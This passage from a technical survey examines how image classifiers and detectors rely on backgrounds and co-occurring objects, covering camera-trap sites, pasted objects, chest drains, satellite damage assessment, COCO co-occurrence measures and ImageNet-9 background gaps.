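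The network named the wrong animal in 19.1 percent of images from familiar sites and 41.0 percent from new ones. A second network, which saw only the box around each animal, was wrong in 8.1 percent of images from familiar sites and 19.6 percent from new ones. Beery and colleagues stress that the error rate more than doubled for both networks, so cropping did not close the gap. It did roughly halve the gap, from 21.9 to 11.5 percentage points. That would fit a classifier that had learned the backgrounds of its ten sites, though cropping also gives the network a larger view of the animal. The remaining gap must come from something inside the box, such as the ground under the animal, the lighting, the type of camera or the distance, which the experiment does not separate.

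Beery and colleagues found that the network needed 10,000 training examples of a class to reach the error rate at new sites that it reached with 500 at familiar ones. Using all of the cropped training images instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new sites only from 80.6 to 83.4 percent. More pictures from the same ten sites add little, and Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow only with many more sites. Detectors lost less accuracy at new sites than classifiers did. One detector's mAP fell from 77.1 at familiar sites to 70.2 at new ones, and the gap nearly vanished when it could use the best frame of each burst of pictures. *WildIng* (2026) still uses Beery and colleagues' collection, testing a wildlife model on it together with pictures from the Serengeti.

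### An elephant in the living room

Whereas Beery and colleagues changed the whole setting, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, added a single object to an image. They cut the object out of one COCO image along its outline, pasted it into another, and moved it across the picture in small steps, running a detector at each. A strong detector often failed to report an elephant pasted into a living room, and in one position it called the elephant a chair. Its output also changed for objects that the elephant did not touch. It stopped detecting a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

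People seem to behave differently, since a misplaced object in the drawings of Biederman and colleagues did not affect the normal objects around it.

To see how common the effect was, Rosenfeld and colleagues took 29 images and pasted an object at every fifth pixel. They paired the detector's boxes before and after the pasting and computed the average overlap of the pairs, counting unmatched boxes as zero. The average overlap fell below 0.5, indicating a large change, in 20.6 percent of positions, mostly because the pasted object covered something. When they counted only positions where it covered no other detected object, the figure was 4.5 percent. With a threshold of 0.99, which registers even a slight shift of a box, the two figures were 75.6 and 22.4 percent. A pasted object can therefore change detections at a distance, but large changes are uncommon, and the striking pictures are not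 typical of a random position.

Context in the usual sense may not explain the errors detectors make when an object is pasted into a photograph. A pasted object has hard edges not found in ordinary photographs. Detectors also discard boxes that overlap a stronger box, so losing one box can restore another and set off further changes. Rosenfeld and colleagues thought the main cause was that a detector pools values from a rectangle, and those values carry traces of whatever else is in and around it. Their example was a partly visible cat that a detector had labelled "zebra". Blanking everything outside the box left the label unchanged, but blanking the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat corrected it to "cat". Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed it to "dog". Dogs do not usually appear alongside random noise, so co-occurrence does not explain this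 error, at least.

Other examples look like learned context. When Rosenfeld and colleagues copied objects within the same picture, which avoided strange combinations of classes, a cow's foot near a television was labelled a "remote", and part of a plant near a person's hand was labelled a "handbag" or a "cup". They selected these individual pictures from the output and did not report how many such cases they found.

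### The drain beside the collapsed lung

In medicine, the same kind of error can make a classifier useless. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, can be fatal if untreated, and the usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded which of the test images with this condition showed a drain.

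Eighty percent of the collapsed-lung cases had a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The network's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, in line with published results, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure mostly reflects patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed and treated, and the network did worst on the untreated patients who would need it. The method depended on an expert to recognise the pattern, but nobody had to suspect drains in advance. A simple program that grouped the test images by their features also partly separated those with drains from those without. Drains appeared in 17 percent of the images in the group with the most errors, compared with 84 percent in the group with the fewest.

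Comparing two groups of patients cannot prove that the drain itself raised the score, because untreated collapses may be smaller or fainter, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues removed no drains from any image. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later strengthened the case by examining a known gap between men and women in how well classifiers detect a collapsed lung. Drains were not equally common in the two sexes. The gap was statistically significant with the natural mix of images, but not after the researchers balanced the images by whether a drain was present. Drains were therefore probably the source of much of the gap, though it may not have fallen to zero.

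Part of the problem is that some X-rays taken after treatment are still labelled "pneumothorax". *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests newer models that take images and text together. Because of such labels, it repeats its main test on a second collection, in which a radiologist outlined every pneumothorax.

Hospital images contain other such cues besides drains. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi cite networks that could tell almost perfectly which hospital a chest X-ray came from. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so this information affected the pneumonia predictions. They also cite a test on 13 collections of cancer tissue images, in which networks were up to 93 percent accurate at classifying background regions that had no clinical content.

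### Farms and damaged streets in 2026

Image collections for applied work often come from a few fields, clinics or disasters, so each class has its own surroundings. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) trained four common networks on each of eight collections of plant photographs. They then cut five 20-by-20-pixel patches from every test image, one at each corner and one in the centre, enlarged them, and ran the same networks on them without further training. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

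| Collection | Task | Classes | Chance | Whole images | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | crop or weed | 2 | 50.0 | 92.2 | 91.1 |
| OpenSprayer | weeds, seen from a sprayer | 2 | 50.0 | 93.4 | 70.2 |
| DeepWeeds | weed species | 9 | 11.1 | 68.1 | 51.7 |
| Cassava | leaf disease | 5 | 20.0 | 71.3 | 33.6 |
| Sugarcane | leaf disease | 11 | 9.1 | 77.5 | 16.9 |
| PlantVillage | leaf disease | 15 | 6.7 | 87.5 | 12.9 |
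| PlantDoc | leaf disease | 27 | 3.7 | 44.0 | 3.7 |
| Oxford 102 | flower species | 102 | 1.0 | 86.2 | 1.7 |

The top rows look worse than they are. If nine pictures in ten belong to one class, a network that gives that answer for every patch will be right 90 percent of the time without using the background. Dalal and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the top four collections with equal numbers of images in each class. Accuracy on DeepWeeds patches fell to about chance. Two of the four networks stayed above chance on WeedCrop, and only one stayed clearly above it on Cassava. OpenSprayer was the only collection on which all four networks still classified the patches well above chance. Even there, a patch can contain part of a plant, and a network that can classify patches alone may not rely on the background when it sees a whole photograph.

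In an older test on PlantVillage, a model trained on only eight background pixels per image reached 49 percent accuracy, against a chance level of 2.6 percent. This shows that the background contains a great deal of information about the disease label. The result is compatible with the table because the four networks of 2026 learned from whole images. Their 12.9 percent suggests that they used little of the background information, or at least little that survives in an enlarged patch.

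The most thorough test of the applied cases comes from satellite pictures. After a disaster, programs compare images from before and after and rate the damage to each building. Damage comes in clusters, so the state of the neighbouring buildings is a good guide to the state of a house. *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined nine such models on xBD, a standard collection with 53,850 buildings in its test set. The models were right about 94 to 96 percent of buildings whose neighbours mostly had the same level of damage. Of the 704 damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones, they missed between a third and a half. Buildings whose damage clearly differs from that of their neighbours make up only 3.6 percent of the test set, so these errors barely lower the overall score. They matter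 more in places where damaged buildings often stand among intact ones. In the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes, 43 percent of damaged buildings had mostly intact surroundings, compared with 10 percent in xBD outside floods.

To test whether isolated ruins are simply harder to see, Guo and colleagues moved buildings onto vacant ground in other streets without changing their pixels, then ran seven of the nine models on the edited images. The models classified 73 to 87 percent of intact buildings placed among heavily damaged ones as damaged, but only 11 to 23 percent of damaged buildings placed among intact ones. The seam around a pasted building, a weak point of the elephant pictures, cannot explain both results, because it would have to make buildings look damaged in one street and intact in the other.

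A classifier that saw only the building and a narrow rim around it labelled 90 to 91 percent of the moved damaged buildings as damaged, and only 4 to 5 percent of the moved intact ones, so the buildings themselves showed enough to identify the damage. But it missed 38 to 46 percent of the real isolated buildings that had been destroyed. Reliance on the neighbourhood is therefore only one of two reasons classifiers miss such buildings. The other is that isolated ruins are rare in the training data and may look different from ruins in a field of debris.

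Floods are an exception because xBD's damage scale defines flood damage partly by the water around a building. A model that judges a flooded house by its surroundings is following that definition, so Guo and colleagues left floods out of the results on moved buildings. Hiding the surroundings lowered the score by 0.09 for floods and by only 0.01 for other disasters, on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also used Grad-CAM on one destroyed building among intact neighbours. An ordinary classifier labelled it intact, with 1 percent of the heat map on the building. A classifier trained on pictures with swapped surroundings labelled it destroyed, with 70 percent of the heat map on the building. These maps agreed with the earlier tests on moved buildings, and using them to support other evidence is safer than relying on them alone. In the simplest test, which needed no heat map, Guo and colleagues painted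 the building out and left only the damaged street around it. The models still predicted damage at 56 to 89 percent of the empty sites.

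## Measuring how one object's score depends on another, 2018 to 2020

Guo and colleagues' test on emptied building sites followed earlier work on everyday photographs. In 2018 Shetty and colleagues erased objects from COCO images one at a time and recorded how a classifier's scores changed. In 2020 Singh and colleagues compared unedited photographs with and without an object's usual companion. Both groups found that the scores of some familiar objects, such as keyboards and skis, depended strongly on other objects. Their main figures measure different things, and the more striking one, Singh and colleagues' gap of more than 40 points between the two kinds of photograph, overstates the effect.

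### Erasing one object at a time

To erase an object, Shetty and colleagues took its outline from the COCO labels, widened it slightly and blanked the area inside. A second network then inpainted the hole, meaning it filled it with plausible background. They erased only objects that covered less than 30 percent of the image, because with larger ones the network would have to generate most of the scene. The inpainting network was trained separately from the classifier, so it could not have learned to produce backgrounds that caused classification errors. The classifier was a VGG-19, an older design, with a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.60 on COCO.

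Let $S_k(I)$ be the classifier's score for class $k$ on image $I$. Write $I-k$ for the image with the target object erased and $I-j$ for the image with a co-occurring object $j$ erased. An image that still contains a keyboard should score at least as high for "keyboard" as one that has lost it:

$$S_k(I-j) \ge S_k(I-k) \quad \text{for every co-occurring object } j$$

One of their images shows a keyboard with monitors. The keyboard score is 4.67 with the keyboard erased, but 1.99 with the keyboard present and the monitors erased, so the condition fails. These scores are logits, and the sigmoid converts them to probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.88. At the common threshold of 0.5, the classifier would report a keyboard in both edited images, which is a context-only error in the first and correct in the second. A violation therefore means that the two scores are in the wrong order, and the classifier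 need not have missed an object.

The strict violation rate for a class is the share of its images in which erasing at least one co-occurring object pushes the score below that of the image without the target:

$$V^{\min}_k = \frac{\#\{I : \min_{j \neq k} S_k(I-j) < S_k(I-k)\}}{\#\{I : k \in I\}}$$

A milder version, $V^{\text{mean}}_k$, replaces the minimum with the average over all co-occurring objects. Averaged over classes, the strict rate was 34 percent and the milder rate was 24 percent. The milder rate is the safer summary because the strict rate tends to be higher for cluttered scenes, where each extra object gives the classifier another chance to fail.

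Violation rates varied widely between classes, and AP did not predict them. The classifier had an AP of 0.88 for "mouse" but violated the condition in about 95 percent of mouse images. Keyboards, sinks and tennis rackets also had an AP above 0.8 and violations in more than half of their images, while zebras, elephants and giraffes had a high AP and few violations. Shetty and colleagues think violations occur when a small or inconspicuous object often appears with one that is easier to see, as a mouse does with a monitor. Even "person" was affected in one image of a tiny person and a larger kite, which the classifier scored higher for "person" with the person erased than with the kite erased.

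They also counted how often COCO objects appear together. Their co-occurrence ratio is the share of images with object $k$ that also contain object $j$:

$$r(k,j) = \frac{N(k \text{ and } j)}{N(k)}$$

For skateboards, surfboards, tennis rackets and handbags, the ratio with people is at least 0.9. The reverse ratio is low, because most people in COCO have no skateboard. Mice, keyboards and monitors predict one another, as do spoons, forks and cups.

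A high ratio can also arise because the companion object is common throughout the dataset. NPMI, a score used in later work on large training collections, corrects for how common the companion is. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) reports that 54 percent of COCO images with a toothbrush contain a person, but so do 54 percent of all COCO images, so the two are not associated. Yet when Plumb and colleagues hid the people in toothbrush images, their classifier changed its answer about the toothbrush at least 40 percent of the time. They also built training sets in which two objects almost always appeared together, but 5 of the 13 pairs produced little or no dependence. Dependence therefore has to be measured by testing the classifier, though counts of objects in the training data can suggest which pairs to test.

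### Traces left by the eraser

A classifier might react to the editing rather than to the missing object. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blanked random squares in a photograph of a flatworm, and a network labelled the result "crossword puzzle". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends inpainting and blurring for this kind of test. Inpainting leaves fainter marks than blank squares, but a classifier might still react to them.

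Shetty and colleagues answered the objection with evidence from semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. Most erasures had little effect on the other classes and a few had a large one, whereas traces of editing should have disturbed the other classes whatever was erased. They also flipped the hole left to right, so that the inpainting filled an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the object in place. The segmentation hardly changed. They showed this second control on only a few images, but together the two results make a good case that traces of editing don't explain the effects in segmentation.

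They ran neither check on the classifier. That comparison has some protection because both images have been through the inpainting network, so a general sensitivity to edited images would affect both scores. But the edits can still affect the scores differently if the holes differ. Two monitors leave a larger hole than a keyboard, and filling it may smear the keyboard's edge. Erasing the keyboard may leave behind a shadow or a cable that still counts as evidence.

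Plumb and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on COCO, hiding objects behind plain grey boxes, a cruder method than inpainting. Across roughly 2,700 pairs of objects, hiding one object changed the classifier's answer about the other in 10 percent of cases on average. The figure was at least 40 percent for 29 pairs, and 63 percent for tennis rackets when the people were hidden. Hiding a person takes a bigger box than hiding most objects, so box size could explain part of this effect. But the classifier also missed more rackets in unedited photographs without people, where it found 41.2 percent of them, compared with 86.6 percent in photographs with people.

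### Roads without cars

Shetty and colleagues measured segmentation by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. Erasing the cars from street scenes, the case in the paper's title, changed the IoU noticeably for the road in 21 percent of images and for the sidewalk in 22 percent. The network seems to use cars to distinguish road from sidewalk, and without them it marked sidewalk where there was none.

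Some of this dependence is harmless. Erasing a plant affected the segmentation of its pot half the time, often because the network relabelled the pot as a trash can, which is what an empty pot looks like. Erasing an object sometimes helped, as when removing the armchair from a room made the network better at segmenting the chairs and sofas.

They then checked the road result on unedited photographs, 258 with a car and 149 without. The IoU for roads was 0.86 with cars and 0.68 without, and for sidewalks it was 0.67 and 0.40. These photographs have no inpainting traces, but streets without cars may be harder for other reasons, such as an unusual surface or a missing kerb. A network trained on images with objects erased reached 0.72 for roads and 0.46 for sidewalks on the photographs without cars. Most of the gap remained, either because the training had removed only part of the dependence or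 because the empty streets are harder, and these figures don't show which.

### Training on edited images

For the classifier, Shetty and colleagues tried two forms of this correction. In the simpler one, a program erases a randomly chosen object from a training image and deletes its label. The other adds a penalty to the loss whenever the consistency condition fails:

$$L_h(I) = \sum_{k \in I} \max\Big[0,\; S_k(I-k) - \min_{j \neq k} S_k(I-j)\Big]$$

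The penalty is zero if every image with the object outscores the image without it, and otherwise it grows with the size of the violation.

To see whether either form helped on real photographs, Shetty and colleagues tested the classifiers on UnRel and on COCO images with a single labelled object. Peyre, Laptev and colleagues had built UnRel to test whether programs can recognise rare relations between objects, and described it in *Weakly-supervised learning of visual relations* (2017). They searched the web with 76 unusual phrases, such as "person ride giraffe", and collected just over 1,000 images. Shetty and colleagues could use 29 of UnRel's classes.

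| Training | Strict violations | Mean violations | mAP, all COCO test images | mAP, single-object images | mAP, UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34% | 24% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Random erasing | 32% | 22% | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Erasing with penalty | 25% | 14% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The penalty reduced violations from about 95 to 36 percent for "mouse" and from 58 to 28 percent for "keyboard" without lowering overall mAP. But random erasing, which hardly changed the violation rate, did better than the penalty on both sets of real photographs. The penalty trains the classifier on the same comparison that the violation rate measures, using the same inpainting network, so part of the drop in violations may come from the classifier learning what a filled-in keyboard looks like.

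The single-object images are also a weaker test of missing context than they seem. The ordinary classifier did better on them (0.62) than on images with several objects (0.57), presumably because an object photographed alone tends to be large and clear. A harder test used only images with at least two objects for training, so no object appeared alone in training. Ordinary training then gave an mAP of 0.46 on UnRel, and training with the penalty gave 0.51, slightly more than ordinary training on all the images.

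Random erasing makes the companion object a weaker clue to the target, but leaves some incentive to use it. In an example from Plumb and colleagues, 90 of 200 images contain both objects, 90 contain neither, 10 contain only the target and 10 contain only the companion. The target is therefore present in 90 percent of the images with the companion and 10 percent of those without it. After random erasing adds its edited copies, the figures are 62 and 33 percent.

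### Comparing photographs with and without the companion

Singh and colleagues needed no outlines and no inpainting. They took a trained classifier and, for a class $b$ and another class $z$, divided its average predicted probability of $b$ on images with both by its average on images of $b$ without $z$:

$$\text{bias}(b,z) = \frac{\text{mean of } \hat p(b) \text{ over images with } b \text{ and } z}{\text{mean of } \hat p(b) \text{ over images with } b \text{ but not } z}$$

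If a classifier gives "skis" an average probability of 0.8 when a person is present and 0.4 when nobody is, the score is 2, the ratio of the two. For each class, the researchers picked the companion with the highest score, considering only those that appeared in at least 20 percent of the class's images. They then kept the 20 highest-scoring classes in COCO-Stuff. The scores range from 1.76 for cups with dining tables to 339.15 for baseball gloves with people. Skis with people score 2.28.

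That last number is unreliable. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, spent four months rebuilding the study from its description because the original code was not available. Their classifier's score for baseball gloves was 31.32. Its score for tennis rackets was 1.26, compared with 4.15 in Singh and colleagues' study. The training set has only 19 images of a glove without a person, and both groups computed the score on a fifth of the training images, so the denominator of the glove score was an average over about four photographs. The list of affected classes varied less than the scores, with 18 of the 20 classes the same in both studies.

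Kim and colleagues also corrected Singh and colleagues' count of ski images with a person from 2,209 to 2,180. The higher figure included the 29 images without a person, so the correction barely changes the skew.

A high bias score does not prove that the classifier uses the companion. Singh and colleagues observe that skateboards without a rider appear from more varied angles than skateboards with one, and an odd angle alone could lower the classifier's score for the skateboard. Erasing the rider from the photo, as in Shetty and colleagues' method, keeps the angle the same.

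For the main test, Singh and colleagues built two sets of images for each of the 20 classes. The positives show the object without its companion in the exclusive set and with it in the co-occurring set. The negatives in both sets are all the test images that lack the object. Mean AP, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 24.5 on the exclusive sets and 66.2 on the co-occurring sets.

### How much of the gap comes from average precision

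AP depends on how rare the positives are, and for many of these classes the exclusive positives are extremely rare. The drop of almost two thirds between the two figures therefore doesn't show that a classifier loses that much of its ability when the companion is missing. With random scores, AP equals the share of positives, while AUC is 0.5 whatever the share. *Match Cutting* (2022), a paper on film editing, confirms this with a short simulation.

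Skis show how much this can matter. Their two test sets share 39,511 negatives, but the co-occurring set has 984 positives and the exclusive set has 9. A classifier that is equally good at both kinds of ski image might wrongly accept 40 negatives by the time it has found two thirds of the positives. Its precision at that point would be 94 percent on the co-occurring set (656 correct, 40 wrong) and 13 percent on the exclusive set (6 correct, 40 wrong). Its AP would therefore differ greatly between the sets, even though its AUC would be the same on both and it does not depend on people at all.

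Comparisons are fairer for classes with about the same number of positives in each set. The table combines Kim and colleagues' image counts with Singh and colleagues' AP values for the ordinary classifier. The last column gives the exclusive AP after feature splitting, their main correction.

| Class and companion | Test images with companion | Without | AP with companion | AP without | AP without, after splitting |
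|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, dining table | 1,449 | 1,514 | 68.1 | 33.0 | 27.4 |
| Clock, building | 835 | 840 | 84.5 | 49.6 | 45.5 |
| Apple, other fruit | 208 | 244 | 64.7 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Potted plant, vase | 482 | 1,058 | 50.0 | 37.2 | 36.5 |
| Hair drier, towel | 28 | 41 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Toaster, ceiling | 30 | 44 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Skis, person | 984 | 9 | 91.5 | 2.8 | 27.0 |
| Skateboard, person | 1,068 | 24 | 91.3 | 14.8 | 34.4 |
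| Baseball glove, person | 820 | 9 | 91.0 | 12.3 | 34.0 |

In the first six rows, images without the companion outnumber those with it, so rarity cannot explain a lower AP on them. Average AP over these six classes is 46.4 with the companion and 26.4 without. This gap is 20 points, compared with almost 42 for all 20 classes. The six are not a random sample, and the classifier barely recognises toasters or hair driers in any setting, so the 20-point gap cannot be used to estimate the true effect for skis. It suggests that a large part of the published gap is an arithmetic effect of rarity, and that a substantial gap would remain without that effect. Even the remaining gap may not all be due to context, because a clock photographed with a building is often a big tower clock, while one photographed without a building may be a small clock on a shelf.

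### Feature splitting

Singh and colleagues wanted a classifier that recognises lone skis without giving up the help that a skier provides. Their first method used class activation maps. It penalised the network when its maps for an object and its companion overlapped, and it raised the exclusive mAP from 24.5 to 26.4 while the co-occurring mAP fell from 66.2 to 64.9. Feature splitting did better on both. It works as follows:

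1. Divide the network's last features into two halves, $x_o$ and $x_s$, each with its own weights. The scores are then the sum of two parts, $\hat y = W_o^T x_o + W_s^T x_s$.
2. If a training image shows one of the 20 classes with its companion, or none of the 20, train as usual.
3. If it shows one of them without its companion, replace $x_s$ with its average over the last ten batches of images and leave $W_s$ unchanged. The network can then reduce its loss on that class only through the first half.
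4. Give these rare images more weight in the loss. The weight is the square root of the number of images with the companion divided by the number without, and at least 3. For skis it is about 8.7.

At test time the network uses both halves for every image. The first half is meant to have learned what skis look like by themselves, while the second can still represent the skier.

With feature splitting, exclusive mAP rose to 28.8 and co-occurring mAP stayed almost level at 66.0. A simpler alternative is to keep the ordinary network and multiply the loss by ten for images without the companion. This reweighting raised exclusive mAP further, to 30.4, but co-occurring mAP dropped to 60.8. Feature splitting therefore improved recognition out of context less than reweighting did, but preserved more accuracy on ordinary images.

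Kim and colleagues reproduced this pattern on COCO-Stuff. Feature splitting raised their exclusive mAP from 23.9 to 28.1 and left co-occurring mAP almost unchanged, at 64.8 compared with 65.0. Simple reweighting raised exclusive mAP to 28.5 but lowered co-occurring mAP to 60.0. Splitting the features without the extra weight gave an exclusive mAP of 23.6, slightly worse than no correction, and using the same weights without the split gave 24.0, so the benefit required both. The method did not help in their test on Animals with Attributes, where a classifier has to recognise properties such as "spots" on kinds of animals that were not in its training data. Singh and colleagues had reported a rise from 19.4 to 20.8 on this dataset, but Kim and colleagues found a slight fall, from 19.5 to 19.2.

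Skis, skateboards and baseball gloves account for about three quarters of the average gain on COCO-Stuff, and their exclusive sets contain only 42 positive images in total. AP fell for seven of the 20 classes, including cups and clocks, which have hundreds of images each. The method helps most in classes with extreme skew, as Singh and colleagues intended, but a few photographs can greatly change the results for those classes.

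The UnRel result has the same weakness. Singh and colleagues reported a rise in mAP from 42.0 to 52.1, but only three of their 20 classes occur in UnRel. Kim and colleagues found a rise from 43.0 to 49.9, and their results by class show that it came almost entirely from skateboards, for which AP rose from 14.5 to 36.7 on 12 images. AP for cars, with 198 images, rose from 70.0 to 70.8, and AP for buses, with 11 images, fell from 44.4 to 42.2.

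Plumb and colleagues tested feature splitting with a measure that avoids the problem of rare positives. They weighted their test images as if the companion object appeared in half of those with the target object and half of those without it. On the 29 pairs they identified in COCO, AP fell from 46.2 to 44.7 with feature splitting. The result varied by about 2 points between runs, so the drop suggests a lack of improvement rather than harm. They suspect that a single division of the features into two halves works for one pair of objects but becomes less plausible as the number of pairs grows. Their own correction, which adds and erases objects so that the companion no longer predicts the target, reached an AP of 47.3.

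### Which error each measure detects

The bias score uses only images that contain the target object, so it can detect when a classifier fails to recognise the object without its companion, but not when it reports an object that is absent because the context suggests it. A classifier that reported skis for every person on a snowy slope could still have a low bias score.

The exclusive AP falls when photographs of skis without people rank low. This can happen because the classifier scores those photographs too low, or because it gives high scores to images of people without skis, thousands of which are among the negatives. The AP does not show which error occurred. Shetty and colleagues' violation rate detects dependence on a companion object even when the classifier's final answers are all correct, but it also combines scores that are too high without the object with scores that are too low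 without the companion.

Plumb and colleagues measure the two kinds of error separately, using unedited photographs and a fixed threshold. Their recall gap is the difference in accuracy between images of the object with and without its companion. Their hallucination gap is the difference in accuracy, among images that lack the object, between those without the companion and those with it. For tennis rackets, with people as the companion, the recall gap was 45.4 percentage points and the hallucination gap only 0.5. But COCO has so many images of people without rackets that about 40 percent of the classifier's errors on rackets occurred in those images. Every image in which it mistakenly reported a racket contained a person.

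## Separating objects from backgrounds, 2016 to 2026

Shetty, Singh, Plumb and their colleagues measured how one object affects a classifier's score for another. Other researchers treat everything around the object as a single background, cut the object out, and test the two parts separately or in new combinations. This method works on ImageNet, which doesn't label the other objects in a picture, and it captures the influence of the scene as well as of those objects. But the resulting pictures are artificial, so researchers have to distinguish the effect of a new background from the effect of cutting and pasting.

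### Guessing the object from its background

In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) made a set of backgrounds by blacking out the boxes that annotators had drawn around ImageNet objects, and a set of objects by cropping the pictures to those boxes. They removed training backgrounds in which the object had filled more than half the frame, leaving 289,031. They then trained an AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, on these backgrounds alone. It named the missing object correctly in 14.4 percent of test pictures, compared with the 0.1 percent expected from guessing among the 1,000 classes.

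To compare the network with people, Zhu and colleagues merged the classes into 127 and showed volunteers 256 pictures. When only the background was visible, the volunteers were right 18.4 percent of the time and the network 41.7 percent. When only the object was visible, the volunteers were right 81.3 percent of the time and the network 75.3 percent. The researchers concluded that people attend mainly to the object and that networks rely more on context.

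The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The background network was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled blacked-out pictures, whereas the volunteers were only familiar with the classes. The black rectangle also shows the object's size and proportions. The 41.7 percent therefore shows how well a network can identify objects from ImageNet backgrounds when it is trained on nothing else. An ordinary AlexNet, trained on whole pictures, scored only 3.8 percent on the same blacked-out pictures in the 1,000-class version. That figure may be too low, because a large black rectangle is unlike anything in its training.

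Zhu and colleagues also added the background network to one given only the object, which raised accuracy from 60.8 to 61.8 percent. Divvala and colleagues had likewise gained only about one point by adding the scene to a detector. Backgrounds carry a lot of information about the label, but most of it repeats what the object already shows.

### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a test for networks trained in the ordinary way. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine to make ImageNet-9: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training and 450 test pictures. They then made seven altered versions of the dataset, some using only the boxes annotators had drawn around objects and the others using GrabCut, a program that traces an object's outline. The last column gives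 the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered pictures of the nine classes.

| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unaltered | unaltered | 96.3 |
| Only-BG-B | black box | unaltered | 34.0 |
| Only-BG-T | box filled with copies of a strip of background | unaltered | 43.6 |
| No-FG | black, outline visible | unaltered | 55.8 |
| Only-FG | unaltered | black | 84.1 |
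| Mixed-Same | unaltered | from another picture of the same class | 89.9 |
| Mixed-Rand | unaltered | from a picture of a random class | 75.6 |
| Mixed-Next | unaltered | from the next class in a fixed order | 71.2 |

They filled the boxes with copied strips because an inpainting network has its own biases and might, for example, fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

The main measure is the background gap:

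$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

For the network in the table, the background gap is 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 percentage points. Both versions of the pictures contain cut edges and traces of the old background, so the subtraction cancels their effects. Subtracting from the accuracy on the original pictures would have given 20.7 points, but 6.4 of those come from cutting and pasting rather than from a misleading background. The network also recognised more objects on black backgrounds than on random ones, so a misleading background does more harm than no background. The typicality gap in later work is calculated the same way, with companion objects in place of backgrounds.

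The gap ranged from 12.6 to 22.0 points for five networks trained on the nine classes, and from 6.0 to 13.6 for five trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more pictures of the same classes hardly changed it.

They also repeated Zhu and colleagues' experiment with their own versions of the pictures. Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached roughly 40 to 50 percent on ordinary pictures, compared with 11 percent by chance. Some of the information in background-only pictures comes from the size of the missing object. A network trained only on objects against black still scored about 23 percent on them.

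Their estimate that a network needs the background for about 35 percent of images is too high. It counts images that the network classified correctly in the original but usually misclassified when the object was on a random background. This network had been trained on a smaller set, and its accuracy fell from 86.0 percent on the originals to 53.6 percent on Mixed-Rand, which uses random backgrounds. But accuracy also fell to 73.8 percent on Mixed-Same, where the new background still suited the object, so a wrong background doesn't explain 12 of the 32 points lost. Training on random backgrounds almost eliminated the gap, but accuracy on the originals was then only 73.2 percent.

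### Why better networks use backgrounds more and withstand changes better

Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet did better on every version of ImageNet-9, including those without an object. These networks had learned more from backgrounds than weaker networks had, but their background gap was generally smaller. The weakest and strongest of the five networks trained on the nine classes show both trends. The strongest scored 45.7 percent on Only-BG-T, compared with 41.5 for the weakest, and 78.0 percent on Mixed-Rand, compared with 54.2.

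The two findings are compatible because a prediction depends on the balance between object and background. Suppose an image shows a fish on grass. In a weak network, to use made-up numbers, the fish adds 2 to the "fish" logit and the grass adds 3 to the "dog" logit, so the network predicts a dog. In a stronger network the fish adds 7 and the grass adds 4. The stronger network would predict a dog more confidently from the grass alone, but it classifies the full image as a fish. The paper's opening summary that more accurate models "depend on backgrounds less" is true only of the gap.

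The gap between accuracy on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand is smaller for better networks, but it has to shrink as both accuracies approach 100 percent. The weakest network was wrong on 23.8 percent of Mixed-Same and 45.8 percent of Mixed-Rand, or 1.9 times as many. The strongest was wrong on 9.0 and 22.0 percent, or 2.4 times as many. Better networks make fewer mistakes on random backgrounds, but a random background multiplies their mistakes by at least as much as it does for weaker networks.

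Later results on ImageNet-9 do not show steady progress either. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021), a vision transformer, a newer design that processes a picture as a grid of patches, withstood changed backgrounds better than BiT, a large convolutional network, but worse than a ResNet-50. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025), Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues list gaps of 4.6 and 4.7 points for two recent models trained with labels. They also list two versions of DINOv2, which learned from a far larger collection of pictures without labels. The larger version has a gap of 5.3 points and the smaller one 6.0, the same as the ResNet-50 that Xiao and colleagues tested in 2020. Aniraj and colleagues' own model, in which a second network sees only the patches that a first one selects as object, has a gap of 2.4. They also test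 it on Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto land or water.

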